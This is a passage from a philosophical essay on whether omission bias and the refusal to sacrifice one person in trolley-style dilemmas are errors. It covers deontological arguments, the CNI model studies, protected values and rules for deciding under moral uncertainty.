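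Shelly Kagan raises a broader objection to the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A natural test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. Kagan imagines a king who refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test counts the king as doing harm, even though he only lets his brother starve. If we ask instead whether the harm would have happened if the agent had acted differently, every failure to rescue counts as doing harm, and the distinction disappears. Kagan and Bennett both doubt that any account of the distinction can match our intuitions and also pick out something that matters morally.

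Foot's account avoids the problem of the king because it depends on how the harm came about, not on what would have happened without him. But it has trouble with a person who opens the trapdoor under an innocent man with a noose round his neck. That person removes an obstacle to the man's fall, which Foot would seem to classify as allowing the man's death. Samuel Rickless defends her by arguing that no threat was under way until the trapdoor opened, so the person started one. This is a reasonable answer, though philosophers still disagree about many cases of removing a barrier.

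A different worry is that the intuition comes from a general tendency to mind losses more than missed gains. Frances Kamm replies with a case in which a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before poisonous snakes reach the town. He can arrive in time only by driving over a healthy person who is blocking the road. Death would be a loss for any of the six, yet it still seems wrong to drive over the one.

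None of these arguments is decisive, but they support the distinction with much more than the intuition that killing seems worse than letting die, so some credence in it is reasonable. They also determine its content, since each is based on the victim's rights or his authority over his own body.

### Why using someone might be worse than harming him in passing

The distinction between a means and a side effect has a different rationale. The person who pushes the man off the footbridge uses him, whereas the person who diverts the trolley would be glad if the worker stepped off the track. Under the doctrine of double effect, an old principle of Catholic moral theology, harm we intend as a means is harder to justify than harm we merely foresee.

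Foot hoped to do without the doctrine of double effect. A judge deciding whether to frame an innocent man to stop a riot must choose between killing one person and letting five die, while the driver of a runaway trolley must choose between killing one and killing five. The distinction between doing and allowing therefore seems enough to explain why only the driver may kill the one. Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander, who would only be letting the five die if he did nothing. Most people still think he may divert the trolley. Foot's explanation can't account for that judgment, which gives deontologists a reason to return to the difference between means and side effects.

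Bennett attacked that distinction too. He argued that the pusher strictly needs only the man's body to stop the trolley, not his death. If the man got up unhurt, the plan would have worked just as well, so his death seems to be a side effect. Quinn responded by reformulating the doctrine. On his version, we should ask whether someone deliberately involves the victim in her plan in a way that harms him, even if the harm itself isn't useful to her. This is true of the pusher but not of the person at the lever.

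Another common objection is that a person's intentions bear on her character and not on what she may do. A bystander who hates the worker may still divert the trolley to save five. A deontologist can grant this and still hold that the victim's role in the plan affects whether the act is permissible, since the man on the footbridge has that role whatever the pusher feels about him.

### Going through the cases

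The reasons behind the two distinctions give different answers about the judgments in the experiments.

| Case | Judgment that looks like a bias | Do the main deontological views support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Refusing to push the man | Yes |
| Trolley and lever | Refusing to pull the lever | Usually as a permissible choice, rarely as a duty |
| Tennis player | Rating malicious silence as less immoral than a malicious recommendation | Disputed |
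| Doctor | Leaving a patient at a higher risk to avoid a safer treatment | No, if the patient wants the treatment |
| Patient choosing for herself | Preferring the higher risk because it involves no action | Hardly ever |
| Parent | Refusing a vaccine that lowers the child's total risk | Hardly ever |

Refusing to push is the easiest case. The pusher does harm and uses the man as a means, so both distinctions count against pushing. Most moderate deontologists would not think saving five lives is enough to justify it.

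Pulling the lever also kills someone, but as a side effect, and many deontologists permit it. Thomson herself changed her mind in 2008. She argued that few of us would turn the trolley onto ourselves if we could, and that we are not entitled to force a stranger to make a sacrifice we would refuse to make. She compared it to stealing someone's wallet to give the money to charity. William Fitzpatrick replied that morality can't demand such extreme self-sacrifice, but that there is still a strong reason to reduce the number of deaths.

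If pulling the lever is permissible but not required, a person who says "I would not pull it" makes no mistake. But a person who says that nobody may pull it takes Thomson's later position, which is a minority view among deontologists. Surveys that record both answers as "deontological" therefore group a widely defensible choice with a more controversial judgment.

Even deontologists who allow pulling the lever think that killing the worker needs a justification. Kamm imagines five people on each track and says that we must not turn the trolley, although the same number would die either way. Deontology therefore supports the reluctance to turn the trolley that Sheskin and Baumard found when there was one worker on each track.

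The tennis player case is harder to judge. John wants Ivan to be ill whether he recommends the dressing or keeps quiet, and nothing justifies either choice. James Rachels used a similar pair of cases to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones, who plans to do the same to his own cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people see little difference between the two cases.

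Quinn accepts the judgment about such cases but rejects the conclusion. He thinks the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, so an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally bad. He draws an analogy with the right to keep the police out of one's home, which is easier to override than the right to keep out other citizens. An unjustified break-in by the police is still no better than one by a neighbour, and may be worse. He thinks blame depends much more on motive and expected harm.

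Quinn's view doesn't support the students who rated John's silence as less immoral, since the motive and the expected harm are the same. Other deontologists could still defend them. Kamm asks what it would be permissible to do to the two villains if it would bring the child back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones, which suggests that the cases differ. Participants in the replication by Jamison and colleagues made a slightly similar judgment when they awarded more compensation for harm that came from an act.

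Scott Hill adds that Smith never had the option of merely letting his cousin die. Someone who finds the boy drowning and kills him instead of letting him drown seems worse than either Smith or Jones, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But that person also chose to kill when the boy would have died anyway, which may suggest unusual malice. The dispute is still open, so credence in deontology only partly protects the students.

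In the experiment by Spranca and colleagues, the doctor's treatment can cause brain damage but is less likely to do so than the infection. Lazar argues that "first do no harm" can only plausibly mean doing no harm all things considered, given the information the doctor ought to have. On this reading the rule favours the treatment, even though it seems to favour leaving the patient alone.

The arguments from ownership lead to the same conclusion. The duty not to damage a patient's brain may well be stricter than the duty to prevent damage, but it is strict because the patient has authority over her own body. If she understands the risks and wants the treatment, giving it respects that authority. The doctor also owes her care that he does not owe to strangers, so he cannot disregard the risk from the infection. If she refuses the treatment, he should not give it, but he should also respect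 a refusal of bed rest.

A patient's decision about her own treatment is even less like the footbridge case. Quinn holds that it is wrong to harm people unless they wish it, and says that without this exception people would have no special say over their own bodies. A patient who accepts the treatment violates nobody's rights. Some deontologists, following Kant, believe in duties to oneself, but a duty to protect one's own brain would favour the safer option.

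*Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) describes a parent who fears harming her son with a vaccine but may come to feel a moral duty to vaccinate him once she attends to the greater risk of the disease. A deontologist could explain that duty by the parent's special obligation to her child. The son cannot consent, but if the vaccine is safer than the disease, he bears the risk and also gets the larger benefit, and nobody uses him to save other people.

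The parent might reply that, if the worst happens, she will have killed him. This objection would be powerful if every small chance of killing someone violated a constraint, but nearly all deontologists think we may drive to the shops, even though driving puts strangers at a small risk for our own convenience. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have argued that a constraint against causing even unforeseeable harm would require us to be as passive as possible. Deontologists treat this as a problem for their theory to solve, not as a reason to be passive.

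Deontology does support some related objections to vaccination. If a test could identify the children whom the vaccine would kill, vaccinating them to protect the rest would be a sacrifice like the one in the footbridge case. A deontologist could also oppose compulsory vaccination because it overrides parents' authority. Neither objection justifies refusing a voluntary vaccine for one's child simply because giving it is an act.

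### An attempt to measure the difference

In a standard sacrificial dilemma, someone who refuses to kill could be following the constraint against killing or could simply prefer not to act. Bertram Gawronski and four colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017), using a method they called the CNI model, after consequences, norms and inaction.

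The researchers wrote four versions of each dilemma. In two versions of one dilemma, the participant is a surgeon who could kill a patient and give his organs to others, which a moral norm forbids. In the other two, another surgeon is about to kill the patient and the participant can stop him, which a norm demands. Within each pair, the researchers also varied whether the participant's action would do more good than harm.

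A person who cares only about consequences will act when acting does more good than harm. A person who cares only about norms will stop the other surgeon and never kill. Someone who simply prefers inaction will do nothing in all four versions.

The model represents these tendencies as a series of chances. With probability C, consequences settle the answer. If they do not, the norm settles it with probability N. If neither does, the participant chooses inaction with probability I. In the standard dilemma, where a norm forbids a beneficial act, the chance of refusing is therefore

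(1 − C) × N + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × I.

If the forbidden act would do more harm than good, people who follow the consequences also refuse. This raises the chance of refusing by exactly C, so the researchers can estimate C by comparing the two versions. Comparing forbidden acts with demanded ones in the same way gives (1 − C) × N, and the remaining answers give I. Because there are four refusal rates and only three unknowns, the researchers can also test whether the model fits. A value of 0 for C or N means no sensitivity to that factor, but the neutral value for I is 0.5.

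*On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) lists the estimates from all eight original studies. In the first study, C was 0.19 for men and 0.22 for women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. N was 0.15 for men and 0.33 for women, and the estimate for I was 0.48 for men and 0.56 for women.

The formula then predicts that 45% of men's answers to a standard dilemma will be refusals, with 12 percentage points coming from the norm and 33 from the stage where neither consequences nor norms settle the answer. For women, it predicts 55%, with 26 points from the norm and 29 from that last stage. Most of the men's 33 points are answers that the model doesn't explain. They don't show a preference for inaction, because men at that stage were about as likely to act as not.

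Across the eight studies, the I parameter ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, which suggests that any general preference for inaction was modest. When participants were asked whether they would perform the action, instead of whether it was acceptable, the I parameter rose from 0.48 to 0.61 in one study and from 0.44 to 0.58 in another. The N parameter fell in both, although the first drop could have been chance. People seem more reluctant to act than their judgments of wrongness would explain, and a moral theory that forbids the act does not automatically justify that extra reluctance.

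In two studies a distracting task also increased I, from 0.47 to 0.52 and from 0.46 to 0.55, while N hardly changed. But the effect of distraction is uncertain. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025) gave 102 students a difficult or an easy memory task and found that the difficult task made them more willing to act and sacrifice one person for five. The difficulty of the task made no difference when someone else was about to carry out the sacrifice and the students could prevent it.

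### Do the participants see the same dilemmas as the researchers?

Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin criticise the model in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2020). They argue that a bias against harmful action is part of deontology and so cannot be a separate factor. They add that the two kinds of norm differ in strength, since the norm against killing a patient is much stronger than the norm requiring a surgeon to stop a colleague.

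The point about strength is serious, because a participant who accepts the doing/allowing distinction may refuse to kill and also think that she need not intervene. The model could record her as having an inaction preference when she is applying a deontological principle. Gawronski and colleagues agree that a general preference for inaction can count as deontological in a philosophical sense, but reply that the model is supposed to detect the asymmetry between the norms, which appears in the difference between N and I. This is a fair defence of the model as a description of answers, but it means that we can't tell from a high value of I whether the participant has a moral reason.

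Baron and Goodwin also noticed that many answers went against both the norm and the consequences. In the first study, 29% of answers did so when both favoured inaction, and 32% when both favoured action. They suspected that participants understood the stories differently from the researchers.

They tested this on 100 people, mostly Americans, using five stories with four versions each. Participants said what the person in the story should do, which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either. Two stories came from Gawronski's set. In one, guerrillas will behead a journalist unless someone pays a ransom, which the guerrillas would spend on weapons. In the other, a foreign student has caught a dangerous virus.

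When both considerations were supposed to point the same way, 26% to 40% of the answers to those two stories contradicted both. By the participants' own classifications, only 4% to 9% did. Their comments help explain the difference. One participant thought people should never pay ransoms, and another suggested quarantining the student.

The drop is large, but it makes the critics' case look somewhat stronger than it is. The second count excluded any answer that agreed with either the participant's view of the norm or her view of the consequences. Participants may also have adjusted those views to suit their choices, a possibility that Baron and Goodwin themselves raise about dilemmas in which norms and consequences conflict. Still, it is hard to read an answer as ignoring a norm if the participant did not think the norm applied.

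Gawronski and colleagues respond that people can follow a norm without consciously identifying it. They add that the model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies. When they checked the dilemmas one by one, the ransom story did not show the intended effect of norms, and they now advise researchers to leave it out. Without it, 23 of the 24 comparisons in the original paper kept the same statistical result.

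A year later, in a second article also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2021) accepted that the model fits well but argued that a well-fitting model can still mismeasure what it is supposed to measure. They imagine a choice between giving everybody a screening test that saves 1,000 lives and giving half the people, chosen at random, a better test that saves 1,100. If half the participants choose equality, half choose the greater number of lives, and nobody gives a senseless answer when the two agree, then C is 0.5, N is 1, and I is undefined. The model can measure inaction preference only when some people answer against both considerations, and in clear cases almost nobody does.

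They also checked whether people who chose action in one version tended to choose it in the others, as a general preference would imply, and found essentially no consistency. Gawronski and colleagues had themselves found that the I measure was the least reliable of the three. In their reanalysis of four later studies, it predicted answers to standard dilemmas in only four of eight tests, while N did so in all eight.

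We therefore cannot tell from the experiments what share of refusals deontology would endorse. Refusals are probably more than a habit of inaction, because answers changed when the norm changed. People were also more reluctant when they imagined acting themselves, which suggests that something besides a judgment about permissibility also affects their answers.

### Protected values

Psychologists use the term "protected values" for things that some people say they would never destroy, whatever the benefit. In a study by Ritov and Baron that Bartels describes, opening a dam would save 20 species of fish upstream but kill two species downstream. People who held that killing fish was impermissible however great the benefits were less likely to open the dam. Some of them would not cause the loss of even one species to save all 20.

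Baron and Ritov made the link with ethics explicit in a 2009 chapter, *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*. The label is apt in one sense, because people who make these judgments follow a rule about what one may do instead of counting losses. But psychologists often use "deontological" very broadly. Baron and Goodwin define deontology as "anything systematically opposing utilitarian choices", because they want to explain why decisions have bad results. By 2021 they accepted that a narrower definition was also reasonable.

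The broad definition suits their purpose, but it doesn't help us decide what credence in deontology protects. Someone who thinks deontology has a 40% chance of being true has in mind theories supported by arguments, not whatever leads people away from the best outcome. Those theories mostly concern what we owe to persons. On Lazar's list, moral status belongs to beings with advanced rational and moral capacities, which fish species do not have. An environmental philosopher might defend a constraint against destroying species, but would need a separate argument for it.

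Protected values can also be stricter than the constraints that deontologists defend. Charles Fried, a deontologist whom Bartels quotes, thinks it would be "fanatical" to refuse to kill one innocent person when the killing would save a whole nation. Bartels also notes that deontological constraints are usually narrower than "never kill anyone", so some of them do not apply to pulling the lever. A person who refuses to pull it because they think killing is always wrong follows a stricter rule than most deontologists do.

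It is also unclear whether people hold these values as firmly as they claim. Bartels asked participants to evaluate policies that would damage a resource in order to prevent greater damage. When participants saw one decision at a time, their rules about harm affected their approval. When they saw both options together, the total harm influenced their approval, but the difference between doing and allowing harm did not. That might mean they abandon the rule on reflection, or that the numbers distract them from it. In the experiments by Spranca and colleagues, however, many people kept the distinction even when they saw the cases side by side.

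### What this means for the three patterns

Deontology most clearly supports refusing to sacrifice one person for several, as long as the sacrifice would wrong that person. It also supports judging harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions when the question is what would justify them. But many of the experiments asked how immoral someone was, and deontologists disagree about whether a harmful act makes someone more immoral than a harmful omission does.

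Deontology gives much less support to a preference for inaction. People showed this preference in the brain-damage experiment even when they imagined being the patient and their choice could wrong nobody else.

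## When does credence in deontology make the supposed error the reasonable answer?

Someone who is only partly convinced by deontology needs a way to decide how much its verdict on the footbridge should count. We can write the credence-weighted average that MacAskill and colleagues propose as a formula:

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

EC(A) is the expected choiceworthiness of option A, C(T₁) is her credence in the first theory, and CW₁(A) is how strongly the first theory favours A. The appropriate option is the one with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

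Their main argument for averaging is that we already do it when we are unsure about facts. They imagine Sophie, who is certain that she must not eat an animal if it is a person but doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about which experiences make an animal a person. If factual and moral doubt required different methods, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which seems absurd.

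### The footbridge in numbers

Suppose that pushing the man would kill him and save n people. If consequentialism is true and every life counts equally, pushing is better than refusing by n − 1 lives. A moderate deontologist accepts that gain but subtracts the constraint weight, k, which leaves n − 1 − k. For someone with a credence of p in deontology and 1 − p in consequentialism, the expected choiceworthiness of pushing, compared with refusing, is

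(1 − p)(n − 1) + p(n − 1 − k) = (n − 1) − pk.

Refusing is therefore appropriate when pk is greater than n − 1, which is 4 with five people on the track. This means p must exceed 0.4 if k is 10, 0.2 if k is 20, and 0.04 if k is 100. These values of k are illustrative, since nobody has established what k is.

A modest credence in deontology can make refusing to push reasonable, but only if the constraint is fairly strong. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in deontology and 0.75 in consequentialism should refuse if k, the strength of the constraint, is 20, because pushing then scores 4 − (0.25 × 20) = −1. If k is 10, pushing scores 4 − (0.25 × 10) = 1.5, and her refusal is an error, as the psychologists would have said.

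Because deontologists disagree about k, she may want to divide her credence between several versions of the theory. Suppose she has a credence of 0.2 in a version with a weight of 5 and 0.05 in a version with a weight of 100. The products, 1 and 5, add up to 6, so she should refuse to push. The stricter version contributes most of the total even though she thinks it is much less likely. An absolute prohibition would be the extreme case of this.

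The mixture behaves exactly like a moderate deontology with the smaller weight pk. A person with a credence of 0.5 in deontology and a k of 20 makes the same choices about killing as someone who is certain of moderate deontology and gives the constraint a weight of 10. So the mixed standard is itself a position in the dispute between consequentialists and deontologists rather than a neutral way to judge it, and people on both sides can fall short of it.

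For example, suppose one version of the footbridge case has five people on the track and another has 16. A consequentialist would push in both. A moderate deontologist with a weight of 20 would refuse in both, because pushing saves a net 15 lives at most. The mixed standard, with a weight of 10, favours refusing when there are five people and pushing when there are 16. By that standard, the consequentialist is mistaken in the first case and the deontologist in the second.

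A psychologist who adopts this standard would therefore still count refusing to push as an error below the threshold, but would count willingness to push as the error above it. In that case, a group of participants who reliably push would be biased. An experiment that always puts five people on the track gives very little information about how far anyone departs from the standard. It would be more useful to vary the number and find the point at which each participant starts to push. With a weight of 10, that point should come when more than 11 people are in danger. Someone who pushes to save six gives the constraint too little weight, and someone who still refuses to save 100 gives it too much.

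The p in the formula has to be the credence in a constraint that covers the case at hand. No such constraint applies when a patient chooses for herself not to act, even if inaction is more dangerous. In the lever version of the trolley case, suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in deontology but only 0.05 in Thomson's later view that pulling the lever is wrong. If k is 20, the constraint counts for one life against a net gain of four, so she should pull the lever.

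This result is stricter than the view of most deontologists, who think people may either pull the lever or refuse. But for most purposes MacAskill and colleagues call an option permissible only if no alternative is more choiceworthy, so two permissible options must be equally choiceworthy. If pulling and refusing are equal on deontology, even a small credence in consequentialism makes pulling the more reasonable choice. A deontologist could object that we are free to refuse because morality leaves some choices to us, not because the reasons on each side are equal.

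### How large should the gap in ratings be?

Many of the experiments asked participants to rate an act and an omission instead of choosing between them. The same kind of average applies. Suppose that Ellen's lie and her equally harmful silence both deserve −100 if consequentialism is true, while the lie deserves −100 and the silence −50 if deontology is true. With a credence of 0.3 in deontology, the weighted rating for the silence is

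0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−50) = −85.

The lie stays at −100, so the two ratings should differ by 15 points. A student who rates both the same, and whom the original researchers would count as unbiased, now also departs from the standard, because she is either too lenient on the lie or too severe on the silence.

In this illustration, the right gap is always 50 times p. The average gap of 27.6 points among the students who distinguished acts from omissions would be right for someone with a credence of about 0.55 in deontology. At least one student gave a gap of 70, which no credence could justify, because even someone certain of this form of deontology would give a gap of 50. A gap of 70 would require a form of deontology that is more lenient towards omissions or harsher on acts.

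Under a mixed standard, it is correct to judge acts more harshly than omissions to some degree whenever p is above zero. To show an error, researchers therefore have to show that the difference in people's judgments is too large or too small, not just that it exists.

The correct rating of −85 matches neither theory. MacAskill and colleagues defend results of this kind with the case of Susan, who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her three options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should choose the third, although she is certain that it is wrong, because the other two risk a much graver wrong. Similarly, a participant who answers −85 knows that her answer is slightly off but avoids the risk of being 50 points out.

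That defence works only if the participant is trying to avoid large errors. If she wants to give the answer most likely to be exactly right, she should rate the silence at −100 until her credence in deontology passes 0.5, and then switch to −50. Researchers rarely tell participants which of these aims to adopt, so a gap of zero might reflect a sensible reading of the question.

The relevant credence is also smaller than a person's total credence in deontology. If half of someone's 0.3 credence is in views like Quinn's, on which the lie and the silence can be equally bad, the right gap falls from 15 points to 7.5.

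### Do the theories share a unit?

All these calculations assume that we can measure both theories on one scale, which is one of the most disputed assumptions in the study of moral uncertainty. We gave a life saved the same value under deontology as under consequentialism, and let −100 mean the same degree of wrongness under both.

Averaging across theories is difficult because a theory can fix the relative sizes of its own judgments without fixing a unit. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by ten leaves every comparison within the theory the same, but gives the theory ten times as much influence on the average.

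MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. On a simple utilitarian view, a drug that gives a patient nine more years of life is worth nine units whatever the patient's age. Suppose that on prioritarianism the value of a life is the square root of its length in years. For a 16-year-old, the drug raises that value from 4 to 5. For a 64-year-old, it adds only about half a unit. If we put the two theories on one scale by assuming that saving a life has the same value on both, a prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units for the 16-year-old and nearly twice as many for the 64-year-old.

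The footbridge case looks easier because moderate deontology, as described here, is consequentialism plus a constraint. We can assume that the two theories agree on the value of a life and differ only on the extra wrong of killing. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) defends a related method. He argues that the content of theories can settle how we should compare them, against critics who say that any such comparison is arbitrary. In this case, though, the theories' content supports more than one comparison.

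In the chapter "Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty", MacAskill and colleagues suppose that, on ordinary morality, killing someone is 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. A person could reject that difference in two ways. She might decide that letting someone die is as bad as she had thought killing was, so that both score −1,000, or that killing is only as bad as she had thought letting die was, so that both score −1. If she were certain, she would make the same choices between killing and letting die on either view. But the first view has 1,000 times as much influence when we average it with ordinary morality.

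The footbridge calculation followed the second approach, and the first gives very different answers. On deontology with a k of 10, killing one person is as bad as letting 11 die. If we raise the badness of letting one person die to 11 units on consequentialism, the four extra deaths make pushing better by 44 units instead of 4. On deontology, pushing is still worse by 6. Refusing is then appropriate only if 6p is greater than 44(1 − p), which requires a credence in deontology above 0.88.

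| Constraint weight (k) | Credence above which refusing is appropriate, if consequentialism lowers the badness of killing | The same, if it raises the badness of letting die |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

On the raised scale, the threshold never falls below 0.8, however strict the constraint, because a larger k also gives more weight to the four extra deaths. A person with a credence of 0.5 in deontology should therefore push in every row on the raised scale, but refuse in every row on the other. So whether her refusal is an error depends on the choice of scale, which neither she nor the experimenter is likely to have considered.

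MacAskill and colleagues think both comparisons are legitimate. They treat them as belonging to different theories, and think moral argument should decide how much credence each gets. If someone divides her consequentialist credence evenly between the two scales and k is 10, the average advantage of pushing is 24 units, and the threshold for refusing is 0.8. Most of that average comes from the scale with the higher stakes. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this scale will often have the most influence, but say that depends on how much credence it deserves.

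I see no decisive reason to prefer one scale.

The lower one fits the fact that consequentialists and deontologists can agree on the value of saving a life when doing so doesn't require wronging anyone, while the raised one fits the equally plausible thought that they agree on how bad a murder is.

The same chapter argues that even someone who is fairly confident that killing is worse than letting die should give some credence to the view that the two are equally wrong. She should therefore have some credence that failing to give to effective charities is roughly as wrong as killing. MacAskill and colleagues take this as an argument for donating a substantial proportion of one's resources. A participant who appeals to moral uncertainty to defend her refusal to push must also count that uncertainty against her omissions.

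How much it counts again depends on the scale. They imagine Isobel, who is deciding whether to have an abortion and has some credence in the view that killing is no worse than letting die. If she treats the two as equal by raising the badness of letting die, her most important moral consideration may be the strangers she could save with the time and money that raising a child would take. If she instead lowers the badness of killing, that credence hardly affects her decision. They conclude that appealing to moral uncertainty cannot settle such questions without controversial assumptions about credences and comparisons.

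### Other ways of combining the theories

Someone who distrusts these comparisons can use a rule that doesn't need them. The simplest is My Favorite Theory, under which she follows whichever theory she finds most likely. If consequentialism and one form of deontology are the only candidates, she should refuse to push when p is above 0.5, whatever the value of k.

MacAskill and colleagues think it is reckless to ignore the stakes in this way. They describe someone with a 51% credence that acts and omissions are morally equivalent and a 49% credence that the difference between them is important. She could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. Under My Favorite Theory, she should do it, even though it would be only slightly better than not acting if acts and omissions are equivalent, and gravely wrong if they are not.

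The rule also depends on how we count theories. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under the rule, she should kill. She then learns that there are two slightly different forms of utilitarianism, and gives each a credence of 0.3. The theory that forbids killing now has her highest credence, so she should refuse, though she has learned nothing that bears on the case. This problem would affect deontologists more than utilitarians, because each value of k arguably gives a separate theory. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in deontology, divided equally among four values of k, would have to follow consequentialism.

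Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a version of the rule, count two theories as one only if we are certain never to face a situation in which they differ on what we should do. This makes the counting less arbitrary but splits theories very finely. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of a person who has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 forms of prioritarianism. She would have to follow utilitarianism even when it conflicted with all 98 forms of prioritarianism.

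MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting for theories that have no common unit. A theory's variance measures how widely its scores for the options spread around their average. We rescale the scores so that every theory has the same variance, then calculate expected choiceworthiness as before. This is meant to give theories equal influence when we have equal credence in them.

With only two options, equalising the variance makes the gap between pushing and refusing the same size on every theory that prefers one of them. A constraint weight of 20 then counts for no more than a weight of 10, and refusing is appropriate when p is above 0.5. This resembles My Favorite Theory's insensitivity to stakes, but it is easier to justify, because if two theories have no common unit, it makes no sense to say that more is at stake on one of them. We could instead equalise the variance over all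 conceivable options, which would let the stakes differ from case to case, but nobody could carry out that calculation. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to use only the available options, though they say they are not confident about this.

They use the Borda rule when theories rank the options but don't specify how much better one is than another. An option gains a point for each alternative it beats on a theory and loses a point for each that beats it, and these points are weighted by credence. In their example, Sophie can do nothing, pull a switch that kills one person, or push a large man. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in each of two Kantian theories that rank doing nothing first. Weighted by these percentages, doing nothing scores 40, pulling the switch 50 and pushing the man −90.

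Now suppose that the switch works in either direction. If we count left and right as separate options, the score for doing nothing rises to 60, while each way of pulling the switch stays at 50. On these scores, Sophie should leave the five to die just because the switch moves both ways. To prevent this, MacAskill and colleagues give each option a size and, when an option is split, divide its size among the new options. Pulling the switch then scores highest again. Variance voting has the same problem, and they solve it the same way.

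Another approach replaces the average with a negotiation. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explored a model in which different parts of a person, each committed to one moral theory, bargain over what to do. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed a parliamentary model, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it.

On the footbridge, the two sides have almost nothing to trade, because anything one gains the other loses. If the parliament decides by majority vote, refusing wins when p is above 0.5. If the two sides can agree on a lottery and credence sets their bargaining power, a standard bargaining solution is to refuse with probability p. This assumes each side expects its worst outcome if the talks fail.

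| Rule, with five people to save and a k of 20 | When refusing is appropriate | Would a larger k matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, on the lower scale | p above 0.2 | Yes |
| My Favorite Theory, with only two theories | p above 0.5 | No |
| Variance voting | p above 0.5 | No |
| Parliament with a majority vote | p above 0.5 | No |
| Bargaining over a lottery | Refuse with probability p | No |

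Negotiation makes more difference over a series of decisions. The consequentialist delegates might give way on the footbridge, where they would lose four lives, in exchange for getting their way when thousands are at stake. The deontologists might accept if they expect small cases to be much more common than large ones. The result would closely resemble moderate deontology, in which a constraint holds unless many lives are at stake.

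For someone with a credence of 0.3 in deontology, refusing is right under expected choiceworthiness on the lower scale and wrong under three of the other rules. So a researcher who calls that refusal a bias has to defend a rule as well as a set of credences. For moderate deontology, expected choiceworthiness seems to me the best of these rules, because a theory that weighs a constraint against lives gives us at least some basis for comparing stakes.

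### A threshold for deontologists

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, is less favourable to averaging. He thinks a deontologist who gives constraints finite weights and maximises an expected total gives up most of what made the theory distinctive. That is a serious loss for someone who believes in absolute constraints, but moderate deontologists already accept that large enough numbers can override constraints.

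Tarsney's alternative relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach at least one level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first even though it pays nothing on heads, because it offers the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2.

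He applies this to a man who has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. The game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. If he did promise, keeping the promise is infinitely choiceworthy and breaking it is infinitely bad. When the probability that he promised is 0.5, painting and the game have the same chance of being worth at least 20, and painting has a better chance of reaching every other level that matters, so painting dominates. At 0.49, the game has the better chance of being worth at least 20, so painting no longer dominates. The argument works equally well if 9,001 and −9,001 replace the infinite values.

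The threshold of 0.5 applies if the man knows how much he would enjoy each option. If there is a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and spoil his afternoon, the threshold drops to 0.4. Tarsney also argues that with enough background uncertainty about the value of one's options, the threshold can come close to zero and can depend on how serious the possible wrong is.

In the simple cases, however, the threshold is the same for a white lie as for a killing. Tarsney admits that this threshold seems much too lax for serious constraints. For example, a judge should not feel free to pass a sentence that has a 0.49 probability of punishing an innocent person. He replies that avoiding dominated options may be only one requirement among several, and that deontologists can argue for more caution on other grounds.

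The threshold does not apply directly to the footbridge case, because Tarsney's argument assumes that one option, painting, is certainly permissible. On the footbridge, pushing is wrong if deontology is true, and refusing is wrong if consequentialism is true. Suppose that refusing is worth 0 on both theories and k is 20. Pushing is then worth 4 with probability 1 − p and −16 with probability p, so neither option dominates the other unless p is 0 or 1.

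If we add 10 to the value of both options on deontology, refusing is worth 10 and pushing −6, and refusing again dominates once p reaches 0.5. The difference between the options on each theory stays the same, and so does their ranking by expected choiceworthiness. To use Tarsney's threshold here, we would need to know whether respecting a constraint is positively good or merely avoids a wrong, and how that compares with saving lives.

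Tarsney tentatively thinks that rational choice under uncertainty requires only avoiding dominated options, though he concedes that this looks implausible at first. If he is right, and neither option in the footbridge case dominates, a morally uncertain person may rationally push or refuse, and neither choice by itself is evidence of bias.

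## Should credences decide whether these intuitions are errors?

The rules for combining theories all assume that a person's credences help determine what she should do. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, denies this. If Harman is right, refusing to push is a mistake if consequentialism is true and correct if deontology is true, whether the person's credence in deontology is above or below the threshold at which those rules make refusing appropriate.

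### Harman and Weatherson on moral mistakes

Harman calls the view that moral credences matter in this way "Uncertaintism", and she sees its appeal. It is sensible for a homeowner to insure her house even if she thinks it will probably never burn down. It seems equally sensible for someone to avoid an act if she is 90% sure that it is a minor duty and 10% sure that it is a grave wrong.

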